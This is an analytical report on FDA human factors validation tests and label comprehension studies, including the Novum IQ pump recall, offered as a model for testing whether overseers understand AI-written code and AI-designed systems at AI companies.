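# FDA human factors validation and label comprehension testing as models for demonstrated understanding of AI-designed systems

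## What it means to show that users understand

Makers of some medical products in the United States have to show by experiment that ordinary people can use the product safely or understand its label. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, relies on two kinds of experiment. In a human factors validation test, people like the intended users operate a finished device, such as an infusion pump, while observers record what goes wrong. In a label comprehension study, members of the public read the proposed label of a nonprescription drug and answer questions about it.

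Most organisations assume that people understand the information they are given, without testing whether they do. An employer hands out a manual, a hospital runs a course on a new machine, or a patient signs a form about the risks of an operation, and everyone then proceeds as if the person knew what the material contained. The signature proves at most that somebody delivered the information. To find out whether the reader took it in, someone has to test them in some way. Demonstrated understanding is understanding that a person has shown in such a test.

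FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the agency's main guidance for device makers, ranks written warnings and training last among the ways to control a hazard, after design changes, which come first, and protective features such as alarms and interlocks. According to the guidance, users have to remember a warning or look it up, instructions may be missing when users need them, and what people learn in training fades. If test participants make serious errors and the maker proposes a clearer manual or more training, it must therefore supply data showing that the new manual or training works. Asking participants whether they had trouble is not enough, because someone may make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints afterwards.

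### The two tests

In the device test, participants use the final design to carry out safety-critical tasks under realistic conditions, without help from the person running the session. FDA recommends at least 15 people from each user group, so a device for both nurses and patients should be tested with at least 15 of each. The maker's own employees normally do not take part. Afterwards, the maker traces the cause of each error and decides whether the design has to change. Where FDA reviews the results, it also considers them in deciding whether to allow the device on the market. It accepts persistent serious errors only if the maker shows that it cannot practicably reduce them further and that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

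The drug test, described in FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), covers only the label, and participants do not take the drug. They come from the general population, whether or not they would want the product, and include people with limited reading skills. They may consult the label throughout, so the study measures whether they can find and apply the information, not whether they remember it. The results help FDA decide whether the label is enough for consumers to use the drug without a doctor. The agency may ask for such a study before it approves a new nonprescription drug, or when a company proposes a substantial label change, such as a new warning.

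Only the label test has a numerical pass mark. Before the study begins, the sponsor (the company seeking approval) sets a target level of comprehension for each of the most important messages, based on how much clinical harm a misunderstanding could do. The study succeeds only if the measured rate clears the target after allowing for sampling error. Device makers set no such target for their test, which FDA calls "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise", meant to show which part of the design led to an error and why. If two of fifteen participants misread a display, the maker examines the display rather than comparing the 13 per cent failure rate with a permitted maximum. Even one mistake among the fifteen would leave the matter unsettled if it could kill a patient and a redesign could prevent it.

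### The legal basis

The label test comes from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Act treats a drug as misbranded, and so unlawful to sell, unless the required information on its label is "likely to be read and understood by the ordinary individual" under normal conditions of purchase and use. FDA's regulations widen the phrase to include "individuals of low comprehension", which is why the studies recruit weak readers. The Act also calls for an assessment of whether a drug is safe to use without a practitioner's supervision, and for adequate tests of its safety under the conditions its labelling suggests. FDA cites these provisions together as its authority to require comprehension studies.

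FDA's approach to devices starts from the manufacturer's duty to validate the design. The 2011 Code of Federal Regulations required manufacturers to ensure that devices "conform to defined user needs and intended uses", and to test production units under actual or simulated conditions of use. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, a set of FDA webinar slides by Hoste, Feng and Wiyor, gave the same section as the basis for the agency's human factors work. That text is no longer in force. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) explains that since 2 February 2026 the rule has incorporated ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for quality management in device companies, and that the agency considers the standard's requirements, taken as a whole, substantially similar to those of the earlier rule.

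Neither law specifies an experiment. The two guidance documents contain recommendations, and a company may propose another approach that satisfies the statute and regulations. FDA does not ask to see new test results for every device, as its staff explained at a July 2026 town hall on *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). A company that replaces the monochrome screen of an infusion pump's programming unit with a colour touchscreen should submit results from a full validation test. A company with a new single-use blood lancet that is simple and similar to products already on sale can submit a written rationale instead, even though a user could do serious harm with it. The manufacturer must validate its design whether or not FDA asks for the results.

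The tests reflect this difference in legal basis. A label exists to inform, so sponsors measure comprehension. A device has to suit its users, and its test covers their comprehension only to the extent that misunderstanding could hurt someone.

### Terms, with one product as an example

FDA's label guidance includes sample questions about an invented medicine, Drug X. One is how many teaspoons Jennifer should give her 8-year-old son, who weighs 52 pounds. Suppose the answer is two, and the maker packs the bottle with a plastic dosing cup marked in both teaspoons and tablespoons. This simple product can illustrate the vocabulary of both tests.

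The device terms come from FDA's 2016 guidance, which the agency revised in August 2026. According to the human factors consultancy Research Collective and Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the revision mainly aligned definitions with international standards and did not change testing expectations.

The *user interface* is everything through which a person and a product interact. For Drug X, it includes the cup and its markings, the bottle, the carton and the printed directions. For a more complicated device, it would also include displays, alarms, the logic of the controls and the training materials. Under this broad definition, a confusing leaflet is a design fault, just as a confusing button is.

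A *use error* occurs when a user acts, or fails to act, in a way the maker did not expect, causing a result that the user did not expect and that did or could cause harm. Results caused solely by device failure do not count. If Jennifer fills the cup to the line for two tablespoons, her son gets three times the dose even though the cup is not defective. The term does not imply carelessness. FDA classes deliberate acts that the maker could not reasonably control through design as *abnormal use*, which would probably include a parent knowingly tripling the dose to make a child sleep.

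Measuring the dose, unlike opening the carton, is a *critical task*, meaning that doing it wrongly or skipping it would or could cause serious harm. FDA classifies tasks by how severe the harm could be, not by how often the error might happen, because it holds that the probability of a use error is very difficult to determine and that many use errors are discovered only by watching people use the device.

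*Representative users* resemble the product's eventual users in the traits that affect how they use it. For the dosing cup, these would include parents and grandparents, some with poor eyesight or little confidence in reading. If the company tested its own pharmacists, they would measure the dose correctly, but the company would learn little about whether parents and grandparents can.

The remaining terms come from the drug test and name three things that are easily confused. *Comprehension* is the ability to understand the label and apply it to a hypothetical case. Another of FDA's sample questions describes Sally, who is pregnant and wants to take Drug X, and asks whether that is okay or not okay. Because a guess would be right half the time, the interviewer should also ask why. *Self-selection* is a consumer's decision about whether the drug is right for them, based on the label and their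 medical history. A man may answer correctly that people with kidney disease should avoid a drug and still buy it, because he has forgotten what his doctor told him about his kidneys. *Actual use* is what people do with the product at home, including how much they take and when they stop.

FDA states that comprehension data do not predict behaviour. Its device guidance gives an example from a test of a blood glucose meter, in which several participants pricked a finger without first using a disinfectant wipe. They had read the warning and knew about the risk of infection, but explained that "that's just not how I do it." Better wording would not have helped, because they already understood the warning.

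### Operating, knowing the limits, knowing why

"Understanding" a product can mean at least three things. A user understands how to use a drug if she can work out the dose and measure it. She understands its limits if she knows who must not take it and when to stop and call a doctor. She understands why it works if she can explain what the active ingredient does in the body. One kind of understanding does not guarantee another, so a pharmacologist who can explain what the ingredient does might still measure the wrong dose.

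Both FDA tests deal with the first two senses. Testers can watch people operate a device, but people's knowledge of its limits often does not show in their behaviour, so testers have to ask about it. FDA gives the example of a device that nobody should use in an oxygen-rich environment. A tester would learn little from staging that situation but might learn a good deal by asking the nurse an open question. The main messages that FDA suggests for label studies are also practical. They cover what the drug is for, how much to take, whom it could harm and when to stop, but not how the drug works.

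Leaving out the third sense is reasonable for a consumer product because other people have that understanding. The company's chemists and engineers know how the product was put together, and FDA's reviewers examine their evidence. Jennifer can rely on these people, but only if at least some of them have that knowledge.

### Why the question now arises for AI

At the companies that build the most capable AI models, that last assumption has become less secure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of its newly merged code as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Fortune (2026), drawing on the same account, reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures effort rather than share of code.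 By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour, whereas before June the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the AI-written share of the company's code at roughly 80 per cent in the spring, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the share at his company at 75 per cent of new code in a 2026 keynote.

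These percentages are a poor guide to productivity. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that the figure depends on what one counts, such as whether throwaway scripts are included, and that nobody knows how to convert it into a gain in speed. The percentages are more informative about understanding. A programmer who writes a piece of code has usually understood it at least once, but when AI writes the code, a person understands it only if they read it or have it explained to them.

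*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes staff at AI companies who describe reading little code or losing track of their work. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." A colleague who posts under the name roon recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These three remarks cannot show how common such experiences are.

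The companies' published accounts of human involvement do not show whether people understand the work either. Google describes its AI-generated code as approved by engineers. Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development work, meaning that the model completes most of a task while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Humans are clearly still involved, but their approval resembles the signature on the consent form because, as Bodkin and colleagues observe, a person can approve work without understanding it. A count of interventions also does not distinguish someone who has followed the code from someone who has only seen it fail and asked for another attempt.

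The people in question are overseers, who are responsible for monitoring, approving or stopping an AI system or the work it produces. They often oversee AI-designed systems, meaning software, models or training processes whose design or code came largely from AI. All three senses of understanding apply to them. An engineer may know how to start and halt a training run but not know under what conditions its safety checks stop working, or why the code handles a failed run as it does. Unlike Jennifer, the engineer cannot rely on someone else to understand why, because there may be no such person.

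A test could not reasonably require people to explain fully why a system behaves as it does. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors question research staff about their work. Staff would need a thorough grasp of a system's architecture, how its code behaves and the process that produced it, but they would not have to explain the root causes of a trained model's behaviour beyond what the industry as a whole understands. An engineer can fairly be expected to know why a program discards a neural network's result, even though nobody may yet be able to explain why the network gave that result.

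## The FDA and IEC 62366 test for medical devices

The validation test comes near the end of a device's development. By then the manufacturer should have worked out what mistakes users might make and how badly each could hurt someone, tested early versions with users, and changed the design in response. After the test, the manufacturer looks for the cause of any errors, fixes what it can and tests the changes. FDA recommends this sequence in its main human factors guidance. IEC 62366-1, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets out a similar one. FDA recognises the standard, but the two procedures differ in ways that affect what a successful test proves.

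### Finding the critical tasks

A manufacturer begins by describing who will use the device, where they will use it, and what they will see, hear and handle. For an infusion pump, which delivers fluid or drugs into a patient's vein, the description might include nurses on an intensive care ward, poor light, alarms from other equipment and several models of pump in the same room. The manufacturer then breaks the use into tasks. FDA lists seven for a hand-held blood glucose meter: the user puts a test strip in the meter, pricks a finger, applies the blood, waits, reads the number, interprets it and decides what to do next. Interpreting and deciding happen in the user's head, so an analysis of hand movements alone would miss them.

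For each task, analysts ask what a user might fail to notice, misunderstand or physically do wrong, and what harm could follow. A failure mode and effects analysis starts from something a user might do and works forward to the harm, while a fault tree analysis starts from a hazard, such as an overdose, and works back to the actions that could produce it. The team might include a patient or clinician, a design engineer and a human factors specialist. They also look in complaint files and MAUDE, FDA's database of device incidents, for mistakes people have already made with similar products.

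The results go into a use-related risk analysis, a table with a row for every task. According to FDA slides from the July 2026 town hall, each row lists the possible error, the hazardous situation, and the potential harm and its severity. It also records whether the task is critical, what the manufacturer has done to control the risk, and how the manufacturer will check that the control works. Severity alone makes a task critical, so an emergency procedure that a nurse performs once a year can qualify while a daily nuisance does not. The list of critical tasks changes during development as user trials reveal errors that the analysts had not foreseen.

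### Early trials and the order of remedies

In a formative evaluation, people try out a design that is still in progress. The manufacturer may use anything from a simple mock-up to an advanced prototype, and it chooses the number of participants to suit the problem. One method is the cognitive walk-through, in which a facilitator guides participants through the steps and encourages them to think aloud. In simulated use, participants work more independently, for instance on a manikin. Employees may take part at this stage, but FDA warns that they may know the device too well or hesitate to criticise it. Design flaws are cheaper to fix at this stage than later. If a company skips formative evaluation and then finds design flaws during its validation test, FDA considers that test to be, in effect, a formative evaluation.

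When a trial reveals a hazard, the manufacturer should follow FDA's order of remedies, with design changes first and information and training last. FDA takes this order from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. In one of FDA's hypothetical cases, a user setting up a haemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood with a fluid called dialysate, connects the fresh and used dialysate to the wrong ports because the two containers look alike and have identical connectors. The manufacturer could fit different connectors that make the wrong connection impossible, or it could make the labels more distinctive. FDA's sample analysis calls for a new validation test of the labels, which still depend on users noticing them, but not of the connectors.

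Protective measures such as alarms come second because they often depend on the user too. In another of FDA's cases, a user ignores an overheating warning because the device has given repeated false alarms. A better manual would do little about that, and the first remedy on FDA's list is to reduce the false alarms. FDA also counts automating an error-prone manual step as a design change. Automation removes the manual error, but the user may then have to check that the automatic function has worked.

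Unless a design change makes the error impossible, FDA recommends that the manufacturer also revise the labelling and any training.

### Conditions and rules of the validation test

FDA sets four conditions for the final test:

- The participants represent the people who will actually use the device.
- They perform all the critical tasks.
- The user interface represents the final design.
- The conditions are realistic enough to stand for actual use.

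FDA allows a rare exception to the exclusion of employees when all of a device's users are necessarily employees, such as the manufacturer's own specialised service staff. FDA also expects participants to live in the United States, since clinical practice, units of measurement and language differ elsewhere, though it considers exceptions. If a disease affects people's ability to use the device, the sample should reflect that. People with diabetes, for example, may have damaged eyesight or reduced feeling in their fingers.

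Before the test, the manufacturer defines success for each task and decides how many times participants will perform it, based on how the device is used in practice. Someone who picks up a public defibrillator in an emergency gets one attempt, so test participants do too. Several attempts may be fair for a device that people use often and learn gradually. Speed counts only when it matters clinically, as with the defibrillator.

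Participants do not think aloud during the session, because FDA considers behaviour under that instruction unrepresentative of real use. If real users would have a manual, it should be in the room, but nobody should tell participants to read it. A telephone helpline is allowed if real users would have one, provided that the person answering is somewhere else and does not guide callers through the test tasks.

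Test participants' training has to resemble what real users would receive, or FDA considers the test invalid. If most real users would receive little or no training, the participants get none. FDA also asks for a gap between training and testing, because people forget. An hour's lunch break is sometimes enough, but a day or more is appropriate where forgetting is a source of risk. Even a day is short compared with the months that may pass between a nurse's training and the first emergency. A good result shows that people remembered enough after the gap the manufacturer chose, so the test protocol should state how long that gap was.

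During the test scenarios, observers record errors, repeated attempts, apparent confusion and *close calls*, which are mistakes or difficulties from which a participant recovers before any harm would have occurred. Participants discuss these events in an interview only after finishing all the scenarios. The interview starts with neutral questions such as "Was anything confusing? What was confusing?" and goes on to each error. It adds to the observation but cannot replace it. Participants may not notice their own mistakes, but FDA says they more commonly complete every critical task correctly and then point out something confusing that could have caused an error.

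Some critical tasks only require the user to know something, such as that reusing a disposable part is dangerous. For these knowledge tasks, the tester asks open, neutrally worded questions such as "What would you do with this part afterwards?", because a question like "Is it safe to use this part twice?" hints at the answer. FDA provides no scheme for scoring the replies beyond its general advice to define success in advance, so the manufacturer must decide how complete an answer has to be.

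### From an error to a retest

FDA's guidance includes a hypothetical test of an infusion device. Before treatment, a user may need to purge the infusion line by running fluid through it to clear the air. The user must first disconnect the line from the patient, or the fluid goes into the patient. Three participants start the purge with the line still attached. The observers can see the error but cannot tell why it happened. In interviews, the three explain that the purge options on the screen confused them. Two other participants, who did not make the error, mention the same problem, and all five suggest improvements. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again. Nobody makes the error or reports any difficulty with the task, and no new problems appear.

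Without the interviews, a manufacturer might have concluded from the observations that three nurses were careless or needed a reminder, and would have counted the two participants who got it right as evidence that the screen was adequate.

If the manufacturer had left the screen alone and promised better training, FDA would have demanded new data, because the participants who failed had already received the training and instructions planned for real users, and these did not prevent the error. More training might help, but only another test could show that. A company also cannot leave a correctable flaw in place and promise to fix it in a later version.

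A retest can focus on the part of the interface that changed, but it has to check for new problems as well as the old one. The same applies when a manufacturer modifies a device already on sale. The manufacturer analyses everything the modification affects, directly or indirectly, and can limit any new test to those interactions. If it made the change because of problems in use, perhaps after a recall, FDA advises showing participants the old and new versions side by side. The interviewer then asks whether the new version would prevent the error and "Could these changes cause any other kind of use difficulty?" Participants' answers supplement the usual observation of how they use the device.

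Manufacturers can attribute some errors to the test itself. In one of FDA's examples, a participant does not check a component's expiry date because they do not expect to be given expired parts in a test. FDA accepts such explanations but warns that a report with many of them may mean the test conditions were too artificial and the manufacturer should test again.

The risk that remains is *residual risk*, which FDA accepts on the terms described earlier. FDA's example of an acceptable residual risk involves the participants who knowingly skipped the disinfectant wipe.

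### Where IEC 62366-1 differs

The international standard covers much the same ground with different names. The table sets its numbered steps beside FDA's.

| Stage | FDA | IEC 62366-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the use | Users, environments and user interface | Use specification, including medical purpose, patients and operating principle (5.1) |
| Analyse the risk | Use-related risk analysis of every task | Safety-related features of the interface, possible use errors, hazards (5.2, 5.3) |
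| Choose what to test | All critical tasks | Hazard-related use scenarios, all or a subset (5.4, 5.5) |
| Develop the design | Formative evaluation and design changes | Interface specification, evaluation plan, design and formative evaluation (5.6 to 5.8) |
| Test the result | Human factors validation test | Summative evaluation (5.9) |
| Older products | Test of the interactions that a modification affects | Separate procedure for interfaces without adequate development records (5.10) |

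The most important difference between the FDA and IEC approaches is how they determine what to test. According to Johner Institute, a consultancy, "critical task" is an FDA concept and "hazard-related use scenario" an IEC one. A scenario is a sequence of tasks performed by a particular user in a particular setting, and it is hazard-related if it could lead to harm. Under IEC's *Amendment 1* (2020), the manufacturer may test all such scenarios or select a subset by the severity of the harm, and may also consider other circumstances specific to the device and the company. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the standard without testing a task that FDA expects it to test.

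FDA and IEC 62366 also define evaluation differently. IEC's *Medical devices* (2015), the base text of the standard, allows a user interface to be evaluated through user tests, expert reviews, design audits or checks against a list of design principles. For validation, FDA wants a test in which people use the device, and it warns that some definitions of summative testing leave out essential parts of its own test. The standard may also be looser about formative evaluation. Jama Software's *What Is IEC 62366?*, a vendor's guide, describes formative evaluation as optional under IEC, although the standard names it in step 5.8.

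The IEC definition of use error is broader than FDA's 2016 definition in one respect, because it does not require actual or possible harm. An action counts as a use error if its result differs from what the manufacturer intended or the user expected, which includes failing to complete a task. The standard also treats conscious disregard of safety information as abnormal use, once the manufacturer has shown that users can perceive and understand the information and that it supports correct use. Skipping the disinfectant wipe might therefore not be a use error under the standard, whereas FDA's guidance discusses it as an error with an acceptable residual risk. Under both, the manufacturer has to show that the warning was clear before it can attribute the outcome to the user's choice.

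A manufacturer that has followed the IEC 62366 process may presume that its device's usability is acceptable for safety unless objective evidence, such as reports after sale, shows otherwise. Assessors check compliance by inspecting the manufacturer's file. FDA's reviewers, by contrast, look at the errors themselves when they receive test results, and they do not excuse an avoidable error just because the file is complete.

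The standard has changed little since 2015. The 2020 amendment addressed 22 points that experts had identified as inaccurate, without fundamentally altering the process. One change placed training alongside safety information in the lowest rank of remedies. The catalogue page for IEC's *Medical devices* (2020) lists the combined text as edition 1.1 and gives a stability date of 2028, before which the committee does not intend to change it.

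### What fifteen participants can show

FDA's minimum of 15 participants applies to each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they perform different tasks or differ in a way that would probably affect how they use the device, as adults and children do. The number draws on a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying computer experience used the same software. FDA reproduces results for 100 samples of each size, showing what share of the known usability problems each sample found. The second and third columns of the table below give those results. The two columns on the right are calculations for a single task. They show how high the true failure rate could be if every participant succeeds, and how likely a test is to miss a problem that affects one user in ten.

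| Participants | Lowest share of problems found | Average share found | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures (one-sided 95% bound) | Chance of missing a problem that affects 10% of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% | 26% | 35% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% | 18% | 21% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% | 14% | 12% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% | 10% | 4% |

Faulkner's figures are a reasonable practical argument for testing 15 participants. An unlucky sample of five found barely half the problems, while even the worst sample of 15 found 90 per cent. Doubling the sample to 30 raised the average share found by only about two percentage points. FDA calls 15 a practical minimum and notes that some types of device may need more.

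However, the data come from one piece of software, and there is no strong reason to expect the same percentages for an infusion pump. The study also counted only known problems, so a fault that none of the 60 people encountered would not lower anyone's score. The percentages also give a trivial annoyance the same weight as a potentially fatal problem. Formulas for sample size assume that each problem has a fixed, known probability, that all participants are equally likely to encounter it, and that problems are independent of one another. FDA states that none of these assumptions reflects the real world.

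A test can find most of the problems in an interface without showing that a given task is safe. Suppose 15 nurses all disconnect the line before purging it. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 15 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^15, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 0.18. A perfect result therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above roughly 18 per cent. If one nurse in six would make the mistake, all 15 would still succeed in about 6 per cent of tests.

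The right-hand column uses the same formula. If 10 per cent of users would make an error, the chance that all 15 participants avoid it is 0.9^15, or 21 per cent. If 1 per cent would make it, the chance is 86 per cent, so the test would usually miss the error. With no failures, a manufacturer would need 59 participants to bring the upper bound down to 5 per cent and 299 to bring it down to 1 per cent. These calculations treat the participants as a random sample of users. Test volunteers seldom are, and they know they are being watched, so the real uncertainty is greater.

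The same arithmetic applies to the retest in the purge example. FDA does not give the number of participants, but suppose there were 15 in each round. Three errors in the first round suggest a failure rate of about 20 per cent. If the new screen had made no difference, 15 attempts without an error would occur only 3.5 per cent of the time, so the retest is fairly good evidence of improvement. But three errors could also have come from a true rate of 10 per cent, in which case the retest would be error-free about one time in five even with no improvement. The redesign is convincing because five people had independently complained about the same screen, and the complaints stopped after the manufacturer changed it.

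FDA gives a similar reason for refusing numerical acceptance criteria: the test exists to find the causes of errors rather than their frequency. FDA adds that the quantities needed to calculate a statistical sample size are difficult or impossible to estimate in advance.

The argument against a pass mark is sound when the aim is to improve a design. With a pass mark of 90 per cent, a manufacturer could dismiss one potentially fatal error among 15 participants, because 14 out of 15 is 93 per cent. A sample of 15 is also too small to show that a device meets the mark, since even a perfect score is consistent with a true failure rate of 18 per cent. And the error rate in a simulation may differ from the rate on a ward, which only field evidence can establish.

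The argument is weaker when the result has to show that people can use the device reliably. FDA asks manufacturers to show that a device's benefits outweigh its residual risks, which is hard to do without some idea of how often errors happen. Two pumps could both satisfy the reviewers even if one produced several times as many errors as the other, and tests of 15 people might not reveal the difference. Error rates are hard to measure partly because the sample is small, since sponsors of drug label studies do set numerical targets. A manufacturer could keep FDA's method for the whole interface and add a larger test of the one or two tasks where an error is most likely to kill someone. It would still have to investigate every serious error, whatever the error rate.

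### The 2026 guidances

FDA issued *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026) on 29 May and put it into effect on 1 August. It covers what manufacturers send the agency when they seek permission to sell a device, but not combination products, which join a drug and a device. The test itself stays the same, and FDA staff confirmed at the July town hall that a product's submission category determines only the paperwork.

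A manufacturer finds its category by answering up to four questions, which FDA calls decision points:

- **A.** Is this a modification of an authorised device, or a new device whose interface resembles one of the company's own products? If so, the manufacturer goes to B. If not, it goes to C.
- **B.** Does anything change in the user interface, the users, the uses, the environment, the training or the labelling? If nothing does, the product is in Category 1, and a conclusion with a brief summary is enough.
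- **C.** Does a new device have critical tasks, or does a modification add or affect any? If not, the product is in Category 2, and the manufacturer explains why it is not submitting validation data.
- **D.** Given the history of the interface, its complexity and the adequacy of the existing risk controls, should the manufacturer submit validation data? If not, the product is again in Category 2. If so, it is in Category 3 and needs a full report with test results.

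In FDA's Category 1 example, a company improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the digestive tract but leaves the interface unchanged, so it submits no new human factors data. This is sensible if clinicians use the results exactly as before, but a change in accuracy could alter how much they should rely on the software, even though the screen would look the same. In a Category 2 example, an implantable pump gets a larger reservoir. The labelling changes to give the new volume, but the drug concentration, dose calculation and programming stay the same, so no critical task is affected.

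Decision Point D is new. In the 2022 draft, a "yes" at Decision Point C led straight to Category 3. humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes* lists the circumstances that now favour submitting test data, including a complex interface, novel technology, a new environment, more severe potential harm, recent recalls or complaints traced to use error, and a device type with known use problems, such as infusion pumps. When a modification affects critical tasks but the existing risk controls still work, a written rationale may be enough. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes FDA's condition: "Such rationale should include objective evidence that the risk controls remain effective."

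*FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) quotes a description of "complex" devices that covers those involving "programming, monitoring, and/or maintenance" and systems with many steps. At the town hall, FDA staff declined to define the term formally. They said that complexity depends on the users and the setting, and that features such as artificial intelligence and adaptive algorithms keep changing what the word covers. They also did not rank the three considerations in Decision Point D, whose weight varies from device to device.

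Specialists disagree about the practical effect. Strochlic (2026), in *Key Updates in the Final FDA Guidance*, expects less validation testing where a manufacturer has a strong justification, and reports that the human factors consultancy Emergo by UL had often succeeded with such justifications before FDA formalised the option. Lenz is more doubtful. In her experience, FDA's review teams expect to see test results, and more companies may end up running a study because FDA now asks every applicant for a category on the electronic submission form. She also thinks inspectors may look more closely at human factors records that companies keep but do not submit. Both could be right, since a manufacturer with a long record of safe use is in a different position from one with a new kind of interface.

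On 3 August FDA revised the main guidance, whose stated aim is still to "maximize the likelihood that new medical devices will be safe and effective". Besides aligning the definitions, the agency shortened the section on documentation and deleted an appendix outlining the manufacturer's report, according to Research Collective. The guidance now defines abnormal use as a conscious, deliberate act beyond any further reasonable control through the interface, which is close to IEC's wording. Emergo by UL notes that FDA also replaced "risk management measures" with "risk control measures", the term in ISO 14971.

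The outline for the report is now in the May guidance, and its opening statement claims less than it did in 2016. The 2016 outline had the manufacturer begin by concluding that the device was safe and effective for its users. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the change began with the 2022 draft, which asked only for a conclusion that the user interface was "adequately designed" and described human factors as one component of FDA's assessment of safety and effectiveness. FDA's 2026 sample text keeps the narrower phrase.

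## Infusion pumps and whether passing the test predicts safe use

Infusion pumps are a major reason that FDA's review of new devices includes human factors testing. In the 2000s the agency received so many reports of injuries involving pumps that it stopped dealing with each faulty model separately and tightened its expectations for all pumps. Pumps are also a good source of evidence on whether the testing works, because FDA has expected manufacturers to do it for more than a decade and publishes pump recalls.

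### The recalls and the 2010 initiative

From 2005 through 2009, FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, according to its *White Paper* (2010), and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Fourteen were Class I, meaning that using the pump had a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) counts more than 500 deaths among the reports, while the later *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* gives 710. FDA found problems across manufacturers, pump types and settings. It accepted that some errors were the users' but concluded that poor design and engineering had caused or contributed to many of the events.

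FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* describes several such designs. In one, the "Start Infusion" key is next to the "Power" key, so a nurse who means to begin treatment may switch the pump off and may have to re-enter all the settings. In another, the screen does not show whether the patient's weight should be in pounds or kilograms. If a nurse types 154 for a 154-pound (70-kilogram) patient and the pump treats the number as kilograms, it will calculate 2.2 times the correct dose. In a third, the screen warns that the syringe holds too little for the programmed dose and adds "PRESS CONFIRM", which leaves the user unsure whether the key confirms the warning or the settings.

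Some software faults looked like use errors. On pumps with "key bounce", one press of the zero key could register as two, so a nurse's entry of 10 millilitres an hour could become 100. Anyone who saw only the setting afterwards could easily have blamed the nurse.

FDA had already rejected that kind of blame in principle. The preamble to its 1996 quality rule, which FDA staff quoted in their 2016 slides, classes user error as a nonconformity because manufacturers should have used human factors methods during design. In April 2010 the agency wrote to every pump manufacturer and issued draft guidance recommending validation tests specific to the setting where people would use the pump, such as a hospital or a home. FDAnews' *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action* (2010) reported that Jeffrey Shuren, the director of FDA's device centre, called this the agency's first action across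 an entire class of devices. The same month, according to Medical Device Network, FDA demanded that Baxter recall and destroy all 200,000 of its Colleague pumps in use in the United States, because the company had long failed to correct serious problems with them.

The final guidance, from 2014, also asks for a safety assurance case, a structured argument that connects each hazard with the design features that control it. FDA inspected all 20 registered pump manufacturers, and in 2016 it put pumps on a draft list of devices whose makers should submit human factors data or explain in detail why the data are unnecessary. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that inspection findings have improved and that assurance cases led to more clearances. Both results measure how companies deal with FDA, so they do not show how often nurses make mistakes with the pumps.

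### A pump that passed

Baxter's Novum IQ Large Volume Pump underwent the kind of test FDA had asked for. The pump moves fluid by squeezing tubing that a nurse loads into a channel behind the door. On Baxter's earlier pump, the nurse also had to remove a clamp after closing the door, but the Novum IQ ejects it automatically. FDA (2024) cleared the pump and published a summary in which Baxter cites human factors studies as evidence that the new loading procedure raised no new safety questions. Baxter tested the pump with its intended users in simulated clinical conditions and concluded it was suitable for its intended use. Baxter's *Novum IQ LVP Brochure* (2024) advertised "350+ hours of human factors testing" for the interface.

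In July 2025 Baxter warned customers about two problems with its Novum IQ large volume pumps. When a nurse more than doubled the flow rate, the pump could deliver too little fluid, or in the worst case none. Customers had also reported infusions that ran too fast or too slowly, possibly because someone had misloaded the tubing. FDA's *Baxter Issues Correction for Novum IQ Large Volume Pumps* lists 79 serious injuries and two deaths as of 27 June, but does not say which problem was involved in each. Only misloading is a use error, so the figures do not show how many injuries a better human factors test might have prevented.

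The July letter told users to follow the loading instructions in the manual, open the door fully and keep the tubing taut. In February, Baxter's *Novum IQ Large Volume Pump* (2026), a letter to Canadian hospitals, offered spacers around the pumping channel, one of which carries a label with the main loading steps. Baxter therefore gave instructions first and offered a design change more than six months later, the reverse of FDA's order of remedies, although a letter can go out long before new parts are ready.

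It is unclear why the validation test did not lead Baxter to the spacers before the pump went on sale. The published summary gives neither the number of participants nor the number of errors. Perhaps everyone loaded the tubing correctly, or some people did not and Baxter judged the remaining risk acceptable. The error may also have been too rare to appear in the test. If nurses misload one set of tubing in 500, a test in which 15 participants load three sets each has about a 9 per cent chance of showing even one misload. At the same error rate, a hospital that loads 1,000 sets a day would have about two misloads every day.

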